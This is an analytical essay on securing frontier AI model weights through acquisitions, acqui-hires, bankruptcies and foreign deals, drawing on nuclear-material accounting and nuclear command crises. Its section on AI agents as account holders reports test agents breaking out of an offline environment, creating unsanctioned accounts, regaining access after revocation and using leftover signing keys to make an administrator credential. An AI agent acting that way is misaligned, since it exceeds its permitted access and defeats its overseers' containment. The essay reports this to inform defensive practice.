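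The intruders entered Starwood's systems 16 months before the purchase was announced, but the purchase probably helped them stay. Marriott had planned to retire those systems before May 2018, but Stephenson Harwood notes that the retirement slipped to the end of that year. The ICO refused to accept the coming retirement as an excuse for weak protection. Joining the two companies' networks sooner might have been worse, though, because it could have given the intruders a route into Marriott's own systems.

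The comparison with an AI lab is imperfect. The intruders had a reason to stay for four years because guest data kept accumulating, but someone who wanted model weights might need only a few hours and could have taken a copy long before any buyer appeared. In that case, the buyer would learn from a search before signing that a rival already had what it was paying for, and the search would also protect the next model.

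### Hiring the staff and leaving the weights

In an acqui-hire, a buyer hires a company's most valuable staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The remaining company keeps the weights.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, including two of its three founders. Inflection had trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft already had a chatbot, Copilot, and told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it had no interest in a second one. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft instead took the team, a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and access to computing clusters.

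Inflection still owned its models and could license them to others, so it kept custody of and command authority over its own copy. But nearly everyone who knew how to run that copy now worked for Microsoft. Some of them gave Inflection technical support for a time under a transition agreement. Inflection's new chief executive started on the day of the announcement, and the company named the rest of its new management two months later. During those two months, the security of the weights must have depended on a few newcomers and on former staff now employed by a competitor. There is no sign that anyone stole the weights during that time.

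Microsoft may have received a copy too. The licence covered everything relevant to developing the models, but the CMA removed the list of items from the public version of its decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many institutions held Inflection's weights after the deal.

The CMA held that acquiring a team with its shared know-how can count as a merger even without other assets, rejecting Microsoft's argument that it had only hired people, as any employer may. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The CMA can therefore review acqui-hires, but it tests for their effect on competition, and a deal that leaves the weights in a badly guarded shell company could pass easily.

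In July 2025, a deal with Google left the coding company Windsurf without its leaders for a weekend. OpenAI had earlier agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that the OpenAI deal fell apart partly because Microsoft's existing partnership with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. A buyer's existing contracts can therefore give a third party access to whatever it buys, so due diligence should cover those contracts as well as the seller's.

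On Friday 11 July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, another founder and a small group of staff. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports that Google took no stake in the company. Google's licence was non-exclusive and covered only some of the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*. The remaining staff had custody of everything else, led by an executive who had been head of business the day before.

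On Monday another AI company, Cognition, announced that it was buying the rest. *Cognition acquires Windsurf after failed OpenAI deal, key execs join Google* (2025) says the purchase included the intellectual property, product and brand, and that every employee would share in the proceeds. Paying everyone was sensible because departing staff often take their work with them. The stakes that weekend were fairly low, and much lower than they would have been for a frontier lab, because Windsurf relied heavily on other companies' models and its own were small.

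### When the developer goes bankrupt

A company that loses its founders may not last. Google hired the two founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, in August 2024 and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. It also faced lawsuits and investigations over harm to children, so the founders' departure may not have been decisive.

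In this case an AI developer became insolvent, though not a frontier one. After its deal with Google, Character.AI said it would use other companies' models more.

A US bankruptcy filing triggers the automatic stay, which forbids creditors to sue the company, collect debts or seize property, such as its servers, without the court's permission. The stay does not protect the model weights from espionage.

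In a Chapter 11 case, which Character.AI chose, the existing managers normally stay in charge and the judge approves major decisions. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee, usually a lawyer or an accountant, replaces the managers and takes over command authority, while custody of the weights stays with whichever system administrators still work there.

A bankruptcy court can approve a sale of a company's assets free of its old debts. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set the auction for 1 December, 50 days after the filing. Disney had made the opening bid. On 2 December the company named the winning bidder for its platform, including the AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to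 some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

An investment fund set up the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, in November (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). A company only a few weeks old has no security record for a judge to examine, though the fund may hire excellent security staff. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI has custody of the weights until a sale closes. The new owner will then have custody, and Disney may hold copies of whatever its licence covers.

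Sellers in bankruptcy also promise very little. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that Character.ai's standard contract offered its assets "as-is". A buyer who later found an intruder, as Marriott did, would probably have nobody to claim from. The contract also left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested for user data. The sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). US bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman to advise the judge on sales of personal data but has no equivalent for model weights.

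Lenders and cloud hosts can also affect who holds the weights in a bankruptcy. A lender whose loan is secured on the weights can bid for them with the debt it is owed instead of cash, or ask the judge to lift the stay so that it can take them. Either way, a bank could end up owning a dangerous model. The cloud host, which has the disks, generally can't cut the company off over old bills without the court's permission, but it can insist on payment for new service. The company's managers may also cancel the contract, and the host might then delete the only working copy or leave a forgotten one on its disks.

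### Does anyone have to protect the weights?

No US bankruptcy rule specifically requires a trustee to guard model weights. A trustee has a duty to preserve the value of the company's property for its creditors, which is a reason to guard the weights while they would still sell for a good price. But an old model may be worth little to a buyer and still be useful to a criminal, and the law lets a trustee abandon property that costs more to keep than it would bring in.

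Bankruptcy trustees have to obey state law when they run a business, and in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that a trustee could not abandon sites contaminated with toxic oil in breach of state safety laws. A state law that required the safe handling of weights might restrain a trustee in the same way. California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes closest. It requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. But it defines a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and a failing company could drop below that threshold while its security staff are leaving.

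### Shares are not weights

The best-known bankruptcy sale connected with a frontier lab was of shares, not weights. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had invested $500 million in Anthropic and held about 8% of it. In 2024 a Delaware court let the managers of the bankrupt estate sell the shares, which raised about $1.3 billion for creditors.

The court could set the sale procedure, check the price and hear objections. It had no say over how Anthropic guarded or used its models, because Anthropic was not the bankrupt company. The shares reportedly carried no votes, so the buyers gained no say either. The largest buyer was a fund linked to the government of Abu Dhabi. According to press reports at the time, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds, so the company, not the judge, did some of the screening.

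If FTX had owned a majority of Anthropic's voting shares, the sale of those shares in FTX's bankruptcy could have given control of a frontier lab to the highest acceptable bidder, without anyone moving the weights. The weights themselves would have been among the assets for sale if Anthropic had gone bankrupt.

### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of a US business. It can also review some smaller investments, such as those that bring a board seat or access to secret technical information at a sensitive company. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it or reverse it after it closes.

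Foreign purchases of bankrupt US companies are still subject to CFIUS review. When the Chinese company Wanxiang won the 2012 auction for A123, a bankrupt US battery maker, CFIUS had to clear the sale, and A123's military business went to an American buyer. A general-purpose model would be harder to split this way because the same weights do both harmless and dangerous work. CFIUS also has much less power over acqui-hires, because a foreign company that only hired researchers and took a non-exclusive licence might not be acquiring a US business.

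Export controls could fill that gap, but they are weaker than they briefly seemed likely to be. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before most companies had to comply, and no general replacement appears to have followed. Commerce can still require licences for embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and certain military or weapons uses. It can also act against a single developer, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Otherwise, a private buyer in a friendly country could probably take a copy of the weights out of the United States without a licence.

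The withdrawal also affects CFIUS filings. Some foreign buyers must notify the committee before closing if the target makes "critical technology", a category that depends largely on the export control lists. Without an entry for weights on those lists, a model may not trigger this duty by itself. Other facts about the deal, such as a foreign government's stake in the buyer, might still trigger it, and CFIUS can also review deals that nobody reported.

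Foreign governments can also intervene in acquisitions. Meta bought Manus, a Singapore-based company founded in China that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025. Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* gives the price as $2.5 billion and reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission told Meta to reverse the deal on security grounds. Meta shut Manus and its staff out of its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By then, the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

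By August Meta was set to unwind its purchase of Manus completely. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus told users it would delete some of the data they had generated since the day of the purchase. But Meta had owned Manus for five months before closing off its systems, and nobody can delete what the two companies' engineers learned from each other. Manus ran largely on other companies' models, but if a government reversed the sale of a frontier lab after five months, the weights might be on both companies' machines, and the buyer would have to persuade others that it had kept nothing.

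### Contract terms and what they cost

Companies could close many of these gaps by contract, without waiting for new laws.

| Term | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent search for intruders before signing and again before closing | The buyer inherits a break-in | Delay, and perhaps a lower price |
| No weights go to the buyer until every review has ended | A reversed deal leaves copies on both sides | Slower merging of research |
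| Part of an acqui-hire's licence fee pays for security at the company left behind | A shell company has nobody to guard its models | The buyer protects a company it doesn't own |
| The lender has a claim on the sale proceeds but can't take the weights | A bank becomes the custodian | A higher interest rate |
| The cloud host keeps encrypted files for 90 days after a missed payment | Sudden deletion | Money set aside in advance |
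| Bidders must show that they can reach a stated security level | The highest bidder can't guard the model | Fewer bids, so less for creditors |

Storing ten terabytes in a commercial cloud costs roughly $230 a month at ordinary list prices. Staff would cost far more. Ten security engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $1 million over three months. That is about 4% of the $24.7 million in cash that the winning bidder offered for Character.AI, which creditors would notice, but it would be trivial in the sale of a frontier lab.

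Enforcement is the harder problem. US bankruptcy law generally cancels terms that take effect only because a company has gone bankrupt, so these duties should apply from the day the parties sign. But a bankrupt company can still reject many of its unfinished contracts, leaving the other side with a claim for damages that may never be paid in full. A duty that somebody has already paid for, such as the 90 days of storage, is more likely to survive, because the company saves nothing by cancelling it. The judge can also write security conditions into the order that approves a sale, and a buyer who ignored them would be defying the court. The attorneys general could still seek their conditions on Character.AI's user data this way.

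## Losing track of copies, accounts and materials

A sale contract can oblige a seller to hand over or delete every copy of the weights, but the seller's staff can do this only for copies they know about. A forgotten backup stays where it is, and nobody guards it, because the seller thinks it has no copies left and the buyer guards only those on its list. The backup has been lost without being stolen, though somebody else could still find and take it.

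The Atomic Energy Commission took this risk in 1947, when it accepted partial lists from the Army, which had no full inventory.

### What an AI inventory has to cover

The final weights are the easiest item to list. Training also produces checkpoints, snapshots of the model that engineers save so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A run that saved one every six hours for 90 days would produce 360. Engineers delete many of them, but a late checkpoint that remains may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and it may lack the last stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse dangerous requests.

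Engineers also make compressed versions of a model by storing each of its numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 shrinks a two-terabyte file to half a terabyte, often with only a modest loss of ability. A thief can copy the smaller file in a quarter of the time.

| Item | Where it tends to be | Why an inventory may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Servers that answer users' questions | Each data centre may hold several copies |
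| Checkpoints | Research storage | Engineers keep them for an experiment, then change teams |
| Backups | Separate sites, sometimes another company's | Software makes them automatically |
| Compressed versions | Test machines and smaller products | The files have different names and sizes |
| Copies at cloud hosts and customers | Other companies' machines | A contract may allow copies without recording how many exist |
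| Encryption keys | Key-management systems, sometimes engineers' own notes | A key is short enough to paste anywhere |
| Staff accounts | Dozens of internal and outside services | One person may have several |
| AI agents' accounts | The same services | Agents may share an account or create new ones |

If every copy of the weights is encrypted with the same key, destroying every copy of that key makes the weights useless, including any backup that nobody can find. But this works only if the lab knows how many copies of the key exist and whether anyone has kept a decrypted copy of the weights.

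Labs don't publish inventories of this kind, so the best evidence about what happens without one comes from nuclear materials.

### Soviet uranium that nobody had fully counted

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia and six other new states inherited hundreds of tons of material that could be used directly in a nuclear bomb. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) puts total Soviet production at up to 1,200 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 200 tons of plutonium. About 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 of the plutonium is enough for one weapon. US officials had identified 80 to 100 sites that handled such material in forms other than weapons, and one official thought there might be 35 more.

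The Soviet Union had protected the material mainly by controlling people. It put the weapons plants in closed cities, the KGB watched the workers, and at least one security officer and two staff members had to be present when anyone handled the material. Accounting was meant to check production, not to detect theft. The plants kept paper records and used standard estimates, not measurements, for the material stuck in the pipes. They did not do complete physical counts. US laboratory officials thought that some managers had kept material off the books to cover shortfalls in their production quotas.

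Russian officials said the system had generally worked, which may have been true while the borders were closed and there was no black market. After 1991 the borders opened, wages came months late and surveillance weakened, so the poor records mattered much more. When GAO's auditors visited an institute at Obninsk, staff were still counting 70,000 to 80,000 small fuel disks at a single reactor. The institute had no total yet, so a recount could not have revealed a missing disk.

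Thieves did take some of the material. GAO lists these as the more significant cases:

| Date | Where police or officials found it | Material |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 1992 | On the way from the Luch plant to Moscow | 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium |
| March 1994 | St Petersburg | 3.05 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| May 1994 | Germany | 5.6 g of nearly pure plutonium-239 |
| August 1994 | Munich airport | 560 g of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide |
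| December 1994 | Prague | 2.72 kg of weapons-grade uranium |

An employee took the Luch uranium in 20 to 25 lots of about 60 to 75 grams each. A plant that only estimates its losses can easily miss amounts that small. Scientists could not trace the material found in Germany and Prague to particular plants, though investigators suspected that it came from the former Soviet Union.

The uranium in the table totals 7.3 kilograms, less than a third of what a bomb needs, and US officials found no link to anyone who wanted to build one. This is only partly reassuring. The authorities found the uranium by chance, not through accounting records, alarms or border checks, so the table can't show how much other smugglers took.

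### What the Nunn-Lugar programme paid for

In 1991 Congress provided $400 million to transport, store, safeguard and destroy Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons, according to GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992). The programme became known as Nunn-Lugar, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Much of the early concern was about warheads. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) reports that 3,429 of them were outside Russia.

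Control of loose nuclear material improved slowly. By September 1995 the Pentagon had committed $59 million to improving it in four countries but had spent only about $4 million, though GAO warned that spending figures could understate the work done. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let American experts into sites with bomb-grade material until January 1995. Programme rules on audits and on buying American goods caused further delay.

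US and Russian laboratories made faster progress when they dealt with each other directly. From April 1994, US laboratories signed contracts with Russian ones and could buy equipment from any country. By September 1995, they had spent $14 million of their $17 million. At a reactor site in Moscow with about 80 kilograms of bomb-grade material, the money paid for a fence, cameras, a radiation detector at the entrance and a computerised inventory. This suggests letting engineers from both institutions in an AI handover start a joint count before their lawyers have settled everything else. However, the Russian laboratories had an extra reason to cooperate because the Americans were paying.

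In 1996 the US Department of Energy expected the full job to take seven years and cost $400 million. The cost could perhaps exceed $1 billion, partly because the department didn't know how many sites there were. After nearly 20 years of work on Russia's accounting system, some important problems remained, according to *Developing a Nuclear Material Control and Accounting System in Russia* (2019).

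### The forgotten uranium in Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union ended a submarine project in 1981, it left about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba metal plant in Kazakhstan. Moscow apparently forgot about it, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. Kazakhstan then inherited enough uranium for more than two dozen bombs without knowing it. Its officials found the uranium in 1992 while assessing what the Soviet authorities had left behind, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* reports.

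In 1993 the plant's director offered to sell the uranium to an American diplomat, Andy Weber. This was lucky, because US officials believed that Iran and Iraq were searching the region for bomb material. The two governments agreed to move it to the United States in a secret operation called Project Sapphire. A team of 31 Americans spent four weeks in the autumn of 1994 packing the uranium into 448 shipping containers (National Security Archive, 2014). Two Air Force cargo planes flew it out on 20 and 21 November, and it went to a plant at Oak Ridge to be diluted into a form useless for weapons.

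The team removed more highly enriched uranium than the declared inventory listed, according to Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat*. So the list that officials used after rediscovering the uranium was still incomplete. An AI lab that finds a forgotten store of checkpoints should likewise search the rest of that site before trusting the store's label.

### Iraq's unguarded store

Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear complex, near Baghdad, had a much better inventory but was left unguarded in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had kept 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of natural uranium there under seal since 1991 (IAEA, 2003). Its inspectors left Iraq just before the US-led invasion in March 2003. The Iraqi government fell in April, US forces failed to secure the complex, and looters got in.

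Reuters reported that US officials could not tell whether any uranium was missing and hoped that IAEA inspectors could. The inspectors had verified the stock in December 2002, so they had a recent list to check against. Between 7 and 23 June 2003 they gathered uranium from the floor, sorted it by type and compared it with the list. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement between the Republic of Iraq* (2003) reports that looters had emptied about 200 containers and could have scattered at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds. That is about 0.002% of the stock, and it could not have been used in a bomb without extensive further processing.

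The inspectors needed 17 days to answer a question that Russia could not answer for years. They were able to partly because the inventory belonged to a body that outlasted the Iraqi government. A lab could get the same protection by leaving a copy of its inventory with an outside inspector. But the inventory did not keep looters out, and the recount did not cover Iraq's other nuclear sites. UN News' *UN watchdog concerned by disappearance of nuclear material from Iraq* (2004) reports that in October 2004 the agency was still worried about "widespread and apparently systematic dismantlement" at those sites.

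### Uranium missing in Pennsylvania

Accounting has limits even in a stable country. From 1957 the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) handled government-owned uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission had decided in 1955 not to impose strict accounting rules on such companies, because it assumed that having to pay for losses would make them careful.

The basic check on nuclear material is a balance:

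*missing* = *opening stock* + *receipts* − *shipments* − *closing stock*

GAO (1967) reports that NUMEC received 21,750 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, between its start and the end of 1966. It shipped 19,865 and had 1,625 left, so 260 were missing. That is only 1.2% of receipts and could be ordinary waste from a dusty process, but it could also be enough for ten bombs. To rule out the loss of 25 kilograms, NUMEC would have had to measure everything to within about 0.1%.

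The Commission investigated more closely and found losses of 178 kilograms up to October 1965. Known causes could explain 84.2 kilograms, leaving 93.8 unexplained. NUMEC's records of movements inside the plant were incomplete. The company dug up its waste pits but recovered only about 7 kilograms.

Changes of staff had made things worse. In April 1964 NUMEC's president asked the Commission for patience while a new accounting officer tried to reconcile the previous officer's records. That November the Commission postponed a survey to let a new officer settle in, and in December it cancelled the survey.

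Many people suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme. In 1976 a senior CIA official told US nuclear regulators that the agency believed this, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Mattson, in *The NUMEC Affair*, calls the evidence for a diversion strong but not incontrovertible. It includes a former employee's account, given to the FBI roughly 15 years later, of armed strangers loading a truck at night. Prosecutors never charged NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro.

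GAO reviewed the case again in 1978 but could not say whether anyone had diverted the uranium, partly because the CIA and FBI withheld documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. By the time a later owner had dismantled the plant, more than 330 kilograms were missing in total. Most of it went missing in NUMEC's time, but some apparently went missing later, which suggests that the process itself lost some uranium.

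### Why a count can't find a copied file

A material balance can reveal stolen uranium because the stolen material is no longer in the plant to be weighed. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so even a perfect inventory can't reveal the theft. Only records of who read or moved the files might reveal it, so a new holder should ask for the access logs along with the list of copies.

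Files are easier to count than uranium in one respect, because uranium can be left behind as dust in a plant's pipes. A computer can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, for each file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a search can find every exact copy on the machines it covers. But changing a single number in a model, compressing it or encrypting it produces a different hash, so searchers also have to look for any unexplained large file. They can't search a former customer's machines without permission.

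Two teams that search separately can estimate how much they both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second team found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all copies, the total is 35 / 0.7, or 50. Together the teams found 47, so about three are probably still missing. The number missing is likely to be higher than this estimate, because a copy that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

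### AI agents as account holders

AI agents need accounts to read files, run programs and install software, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to shut them out. The OpenAI agents responsible were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They were trying to get a good score, not to steal secrets for a rival. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part in unsanctioned communication.

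OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many of the company's test agents shared one credential, which makes it harder to tell from a log which agent did what. On 5 July staff found an account that the agents had created. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the affected service. By 8 July, OpenAI says, agents had got back onto the internet without permission.

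On 19 July a model in a separate test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to create a new administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI later encrypted the research model mainly responsible and cut off researchers' access to it. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

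OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for this test, which did not involve a handover. It later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Ordinary office agents are therefore much less likely to behave this way. But the incident also showed how easily even a single company can overlook a warning. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the unsanctioned channel in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not realise how important that sighting was. After a handover, the team that saw it might no longer work there.

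Agents may have created machine accounts that are missing from the old holder's list, so a new holder that closes only the listed accounts may leave others open. Its engineers should check the list against the system's own record of new accounts. They should also replace the signing keys, because anyone with an old key may be able to issue new credentials that the system accepts as genuine.

It is safer to stop the agents before revoking their access, because a running agent may look for another way in. The engineers can then restart the agents on clean machines, without the notes and files that earlier agents left. Each agent should have its own account, with an expiry date and a named person responsible for it.

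Replacing everything at once can also disrupt work. If a lab has 5,000 machine accounts and 2% of them support something that nobody documented, closing them all overnight will cause 100 failures when the staff are already busy. Working in batches makes the failures easier to handle but leaves some old accounts open for longer, so the first batch should include the accounts that can read weights or issue credentials.

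## Who could order a nuclear launch when leadership was in doubt

When an institution takes over a frontier AI system, its staff still need to agree on who may give orders, even if it has found every copy and closed every old account. Governments with nuclear weapons have faced this problem when a leader was absent, distrusted or under arrest.

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Feaver (1992), in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, called this the always/never problem. Steps that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. If a government spreads its weapons out and lets local commanders fire them, an enemy can't disarm it by killing one person, but many more people are able to start a war. If it keeps the weapons in a few places and the codes in the capital, fewer people can start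 a war, but an enemy could disarm it by killing its leader. Narang (2020) calls the first arrangement delegative and the second assertive.

Doubt about who is president makes it harder to ensure that officers obey lawful launch orders and refuse unlawful ones. If two people claim the office, officers risk carrying out an unlawful order if they obey both and ignoring a lawful one if they obey neither. If nobody can reach the president, someone else must be able to order a launch, or an enemy could prevent one by cutting a telephone line. But this also gives domestic plotters a reason to cut the president off, since the authority to launch would then pass to someone else.

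Legal authority, technical ability and willingness to obey can lie with different people. A US president has the legal authority to order a launch but can't fire a missile without officers who obey. Until the early 1990s, the commander of an American missile submarine was technically able to launch without outside input (Sokolski and Tertrais, *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, 2013) but had no authority to do so.

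### A nuclear test during the generals' putsch

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals launched a coup in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan in the Sahara, a team was preparing France's fourth nuclear test. The device wasn't ready, and the test had slipped to 1 May. De Gaulle ordered the team to go ahead on or after 24 April. General Maurice Challe, who led the coup, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who ran the tests, and asked him to "keep it for us".

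De Gaulle clearly had legal authority, but it was unclear whether Thiry would obey him. Thiry gave Challe a vague answer and hesitated for about a day. The base got its supplies from Algiers, and on 23 April the general commanding the Sahara region sided with the rebels. His headquarters told every unit there to obey Challe. Some troops at Reggan openly sympathised with the coup, so the base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. Thiry's team set off the device at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April, about four hours after the leaders of the coup had given up. The explosion yielded about one kiloton instead of the planned 6 to 18.

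Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructed these events for the 2013 book, thinks the rebels never came close to controlling the device. They had no plan to capture it and would have had to fly a regiment south to do so. They also could not have used it as a weapon, because the mechanism for assembling it was in a test tower about 50 kilometres from where it was stored. He thinks de Gaulle brought the test forward mainly to show who was in charge.

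Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, writing in the same book, are less reassured, because the outcome depended on Thiry, who seriously considered the rebels' request. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at RAND, dismissed the story in 2008. But according to RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), his later book treats it as a case in which the generals might conceivably have obtained a nuclear device. The rebels could at least have used the device to bargain with Paris, and no lock would have prevented that if Thiry had sided with them.

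### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

In two American cases, senior officials worried about what the president himself might order. In July 1974, as Richard Nixon faced impeachment over Watergate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger met General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Taylor, writing for the Warfare History Network, quotes Schlesinger's recollection that he told Brown every order from the White House must come to him immediately. Taylor also quotes Brown, who said the normal process would have brought any such order to him within two minutes anyway.

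It is uncertain how much Schlesinger did. The Washington Post reported the story on 22 August 1974, two weeks after Nixon resigned, and the historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked it, according to Pearls and Irritations. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* treats the story as a myth. However, the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office accepts that Schlesinger made sure Nixon gave the military no improper orders. A defence secretary may ask to be told of orders, but has no legal veto over a president's decision to launch. Nixon is not known to have given an order that would have tested the arrangement.

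On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met senior officers to discuss launch procedures. According to a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, he told them to consult him before carrying out any order to attack, asked each to agree aloud and regarded their answers as an oath (The Japan Times, 2021). Milley (2021) says in *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* that he only went over the existing procedures with his staff. He had just assured Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, that the president alone could order a launch but could not carry one out alone. He also told the acting defence secretary about her call.

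The two accounts differ on a point of law. By statute, the chairman advises the president and commands nobody. But the procedures Milley describes require a conference, which includes the chairman, to authenticate a launch order and discuss its legality. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021), in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, likewise found that Defense Department guidelines include him in the discussion. Milley could lawfully remind officers of that conference, but telling them to disobey a valid order until he had approved it would have given a veto to someone without command authority. He wrote his memo to answer criticism in Congress, and the book relies on what its sources said, so neither establishes what the officers thought they had promised.

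In both years, the president risked losing control to subordinates who might have refused an order, but nobody came close to stealing a weapon. A refusal could have been a failure or a safeguard, depending on the order.

### A president in surgery

On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan, who had surgery that afternoon. Vice President George Bush was on a plane from Texas. The cabinet did not use the constitutional procedure for making Bush acting president. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told reporters that he was in control at the White House until Bush returned. He also described himself as next in line, though by law the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate came before him. Haig argued with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over whether Weinberger had raised the alert level of US bombers.

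Meanwhile, Reagan's authentication codes, which a president uses to prove his identity to the Pentagon, were in an FBI evidence bag. An FBI agent couldn't have started a war with them, so the protection against unauthorized launch (the "never" half of the problem) was fairly secure. The ability to launch on a valid order (the "always" half) was less secure, because if a Soviet attack had begun that afternoon, officers might have received instructions from Haig, Weinberger and the vice president, who was on a plane.

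Secret instructions may have covered periods when leadership was in doubt. In October 1968 Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told President Lyndon Johnson that there were instructions for releasing nuclear weapons if the president were killed or could not be found, according to *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968). The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Gerald Ford put emergency instructions into effect on 9 August 1974, the day he succeeded Nixon. If similar instructions were in force in 1981, there may have been less confusion among the people responsible for a launch than there was in public.

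Codes can also be misplaced in an ordinary handover. Sokolski and Tertrais list an incident from May 1981 in which François Mitterrand reportedly left France's launch codes at home in the suit he had worn the day before. His predecessor had just given him the codes. When Johnson took office in 1963, an aide reportedly discovered that nobody had updated the president's codes for six months. Both stories come from magazine articles, so the details may be unreliable.

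### Gorbachev's briefcase

On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet officials who wanted to hold the country together confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. Officers on duty about 100 metres away kept a briefcase called Cheget, with which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff had briefcases too.

Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates what the officers later told prosecutors. At 16:32 all their lines went dead except a radio telephone to the local exchange, and the exchange soon stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior duty officer that this was how it should be and would last 24 hours. The next morning the unit's commander in Moscow heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The general staff then recalled the crew, who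 erased the briefcase's memory and flew back with it. Gorbachev regained control on 21 August, about 73 hours after losing it.

Experts disagree about who could have ordered a launch in those three days. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat who also wrote for the 2013 book, argues that the two other briefcases became fully usable once the system registered the president as out of contact, so the plotters could raise the alert level and order a launch if the early-warning system detected an attack. Tsypkin says that operators in Moscow deactivated both briefcases, and that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the strategic forces. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), a Soviet expert told the US Senate in September 1991 that first use of the weapons required the consent of three top leaders and of those commanders.

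Even on Tsypkin's account, the general staff could have launched in retaliation without a president. A false alarm might therefore have led to a real strike, even though starting a war was probably very hard. Sokov also reports that on 19 August ground crews near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft, and that submarines in port were ready to fire. This alert lasted only hours, and the evidence is thin, since the Khabarovsk story comes from one unnamed navigator. But if the alert happened, the three commanders had not blocked every order from the plotters.

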